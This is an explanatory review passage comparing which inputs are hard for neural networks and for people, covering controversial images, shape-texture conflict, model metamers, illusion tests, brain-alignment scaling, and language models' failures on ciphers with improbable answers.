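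Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 controversial images with four adversarially trained networks. They searched among the outputs of an image generator to avoid meaningless noise, so most images looked like some kind of object. Sixty people then chose between two categories, such as lion and container ship. Each network matched 48.6% to 51.3% of individual choices, while the majority vote of other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8%.

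The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. The two networks used to make each image give opposite answers, so every human choice matches exactly one of them. The average over the four networks therefore has to be about 50%, however human-like they are as a group. The scores are still informative because no network stood out. One with human category boundaries would have scored around 85%, and the others would have scored lower. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These networks predict people's choices clearly better than chance, but a substantial gap remains in 2026.

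### The shape of one object and the texture of another

Geirhos and others tested in 2018 which features networks use by separating two that normally go together. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Their measure, shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

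People had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with about 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When the researchers trained the same architecture on images with randomised textures, its shape bias rose to about 81%. The objective was still to name the object, but texture no longer helped identify it. By 2023, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on ordinary images, had reached 87%.

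Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found flaws in the test that affect the results for both people and models. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are allowed. When convolutional networks could choose among all their categories, they identified the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, a shape bias of 16%. Limiting them to a preselected set raised these figures to 20% and 30%, and the shape bias to 40%.

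Many of the textures are hard for people to recognise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers agreed at 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Someone who can't tell what a texture belongs to has little choice but to answer with the shape. These flaws cast more doubt on the size of the difference between people and networks than on its direction.

Kim and colleagues therefore built a test that presents shape and texture in separate images, and people's agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. Even this difference doesn't measure a preference, because the two sets of images show different objects, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture.

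### Images that only the model recognises

In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. Feather and others (2023) made the equivalent for networks. They took a natural image or sound $x_0$, started from noise, and adjusted the noise until one layer of the network responded to it almost exactly as to the original:

$$\min_x \; \lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\rVert^2$$

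Since later layers receive only the output of layer $\ell$, the network treats the two inputs as the same. If people also did, the network would be discarding information that people ignore too. But people often couldn't recognise metamers made from late layers at all. This was true for both vision and hearing networks, whether or not they were trained with labels.

Every classifier has to discard some information, such as an object's position, because a chair remains a chair when it moves to the left. A layer that passes on only the sum of two pixels, for example, can't distinguish the values 3 and 1 from 0 and 4. The training objective rewards discarding whatever doesn't affect the label in the training images, but it doesn't determine how the network treats images unlike those. Consistent with this, the metamers that people failed to recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks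 too, so much of what a network ignores seems peculiar to that network.

Adversarial training and other changes made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than models did. In 2025, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* still listed metamers among the phenomena that are hard to model without additional tricks. Metamers are strong evidence that people and models process inputs differently, but weaker evidence about what each finds hard in everyday life, since nobody encounters such images outside a laboratory.

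### Classic psychology experiments as tests

Psychologists already have many stimuli that isolate one property of vision. In 2022, Bowers and others argued that researchers had largely ignored these stimuli and relied instead on benchmarks of natural images in which several cues occur together. In *MindSet* (2026), Biscione, Montero and colleagues turned 30 experiments that use such stimuli into image sets and tested 15 networks on nine of the sets. Most of the networks score highly on Brain-Score, a benchmark of similarity to primate vision.

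For illusions, they attached a small readout to a network, trained the readout to estimate sizes in scrambled versions of the figure, and then tested it on the illusion itself. For other experiments, they compared the network's vectors for pairs of images or had the network classify images.

| Stimulus | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Partly covered shape | Complete it behind the object in front | Similar pattern |
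| Jastrow illusion (two identical arcs, one above the other) | See the lower arc as longer | Mostly the same, but some estimates were ten times the real size |
| Ebbinghaus illusion (a circle among larger or smaller ones) | See it as larger among small circles | Mixed |
| Müller-Lyer illusion (equal lines with fins at the ends) | See the line with outward fins as longer | Mostly no illusion |
| Changed relation between an object's parts | More sensitive to it than to a change of position | No such difference |
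| Drawings of familiar objects, such as dotted outlines | Over 90% correct | Well below people |

These results come from the layer with the largest effect in each network, and some of the similarities disappeared under closer analysis. The list also mixes two kinds of failure. An illusion is an error, so a network that doesn't show it may be estimating lengths more accurately than a person. Dotted outlines are easy for people, so a network that fails on them needs information that people don't.

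Defenders of neural networks as models of vision replied to Bowers and others in 2023. DiCarlo and others argued that science needs models that can process any image and a common way to evaluate them. Golan and others described deep networks as a language for expressing hypotheses, rather than a single hypothesis. On that view, the failure of 15 networks counts against those networks but not the whole approach. Biscione and colleagues largely accept this, as they expect researchers can build networks that succeed on many of the tests.

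The training objective may be one of the things to change. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) reports that networks trained to reconstruct images from edges reproduce illusions in which people see a surface filled in, and that image-generating diffusion models show human-like shifts in brightness. The table covers different illusions, so these results don't show that training on reconstruction would produce the Müller-Lyer effect.

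### Better recognition without a better match to the brain

In the 2010s, networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted activity in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, an area that responds to complex objects. This trend became an important argument for goal-driven modelling. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that the trend had reversed. They compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys saw each image in many positions, which let the researchers map the parts that made the neurons respond. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9%. Neither learning without labels nor adversarial training removed the trade-off between recognising objects and predicting neurons.

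This may be because, in the maps, the neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues that go with faces, while the best-fitting units of one highly accurate network responded strongly to the background. But the evidence is narrow, because each monkey saw only 14 images and the recordings came from areas chosen for their response to faces.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* extended the comparison to hundreds of networks and to human data. About 30% of the networks recognised objects as accurately as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. The paper also compared the networks with maps of the image regions that people consider important for recognising an object. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the maps best, accounting for about half of the variance. As networks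 became more accurate, they relied more on other features, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

Linsley and colleagues could partly reverse the decline by adding human data to the objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \times \text{mismatch with human importance maps}$$

Six networks trained this way predicted the neurons better than any of the others. The architectures could therefore match the neurons more closely than they did after ordinary training. This counts against the simplest form of the general-objective hypothesis, because the closer match came from information about people.

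Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, provide the most careful evidence from the goal-driven side. They trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions, because public models differ in too many respects at once. With $C$ as training compute in units of $10^{13}$ operations, their fitted curves are

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{brain}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

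The match to the brain levels off at 0.48. The match to behaviour, measured by which objects primates and networks confuse in 240 images, keeps rising towards 1. But according to the formula, halving the remaining distance takes about 100,000 times as much compute.

The two groups disagree about whether the match to the brain falls or stops improving. Gokce and Schrimpf trained mainly on two collections of one to two million images, so their networks may not have reached the range where Linsley and colleagues saw the steepest decline. Both groups conclude that larger classifiers alone won't yield better models of the visual cortex.

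For human-like difficulty, the behavioural curve matters more, and it favours the hypothesis. But it describes a fixed set of images, and Reznik and colleagues found that highly accurate networks can still disagree with people on images chosen to expose differences. Human-like errors also don't always require greater accuracy. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), a network built to resemble successive visual areas had much lower ImageNet accuracy than its competitors, but classifiers using an early stage of it matched people best.

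### Simple tasks with improbable answers

Researchers have also made controversial stimuli for language. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite order of likelihood, and asked people which sentence was more likely to occur. The pairs revealed differences between models that otherwise seemed equally human-like. GPT-2 matched people's judgments best, but it still had clear shortcomings.

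In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and others used the training objective to predict where language models should fail, rather than searching for disagreements. A model that has learned to predict text should find a task harder when the right answer is an improbable string, even if the task is simple and has only one correct answer.

A shift cipher is a good example. If every letter moves two places forward in the alphabet, "cat" becomes "ecv" and "cap" becomes "ecr". Suppose a message reads "The dog chased the cap", and a model decodes letters imperfectly, so that the coded word favours "cap" over "cat" by a factor of 20. If "cat" is 100 times as likely in this sentence, then by Bayes' rule

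$$\frac{P(\text{cap}\mid\text{code})}{P(\text{cat}\mid\text{code})} = 20 \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{5}$$

The model would answer "cat" five times out of six. If the message had been "cat", the same decoding ability would have favoured the right answer by 2,000 to 1. These numbers are invented. A person who moves each letter back two places does the same work for both words. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable string and 13% when it was improbable.

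Probability influences a model's answer less as the evidence from the code becomes stronger, so a model that decodes each letter reliably should barely be affected by it. Reasoning models can do this by working through the letters in writing. McCoy and others (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was much more accurate than its predecessors on many such tasks. It still did better, and wrote fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer or the task was common. The 2026 models are far more capable than o1, so its results are a poor guide to how large the effect is now.

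"Cat" is a competing answer here, just as Chicago is for the capital of Illinois. People can make the same kind of mistake, as when proofreaders overlook an error because they expect the correct word. But people who know the rule can set their expectations aside, which GPT-4 often failed to do. The same training objective can therefore produce a human-like difficulty in one task and a greater difficulty than people have in another.

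### Inputs that are hard for only one side

Some inputs are hard for people but easy for networks. Biscione and colleagues describe images in which the top part of an object is mirrored, which leaves most local features intact but disrupts the overall shape. People recognise these objects much less well than unaltered ones, while networks typically do about as well on both. The table compares such one-sided difficulties with what the training objective rewards.

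| Input | Who has difficulty | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Dotted outlines, or a misleading texture | Networks trained on photographs | Using texture, which usually identifies the object in a photograph |
| Familiar parts in the wrong arrangement | People | Using any local feature that predicts the label |
| Metamers and noise-like controversial images | People, while the target network answers confidently | Nothing in particular, since such images don't occur in training |
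| A simple rule with an improbable answer | Language models | Favouring probable strings when the evidence is inconclusive |

In the first three cases, an ordinary classifier can reach a low loss without solving the problem as people do. These cases limit the general-objective hypothesis to inputs similar enough to the training data, where success requires something like the human solution. The cipher is a more serious problem for the hypothesis, because the objective itself would lead us to expect models to differ from people there.

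Many classifiers differ from people in the same way, by relying on texture, as Bosch and colleagues would expect of systems that developed under similar constraints. But metamers tend to be specific to one network, which fits better with the view that networks share a common core and differ in incidental ways.

Nearly all of these tests compare final answers. A network could give human answers to every stimulus and still differ from people in which stimuli are harder for it. It could also fail on dotted outlines, while the same ordinary photographs could be hard for it and for people. To test the hypothesis about processing, researchers could apply Golan and colleagues' method to prediction depth. They would train two models with different objectives and select questions that both answer correctly with equal confidence, but that one model settles in an early layer and the other in a late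 layer. People's response times on those questions would show which objective produces the more human-like order of difficulty.
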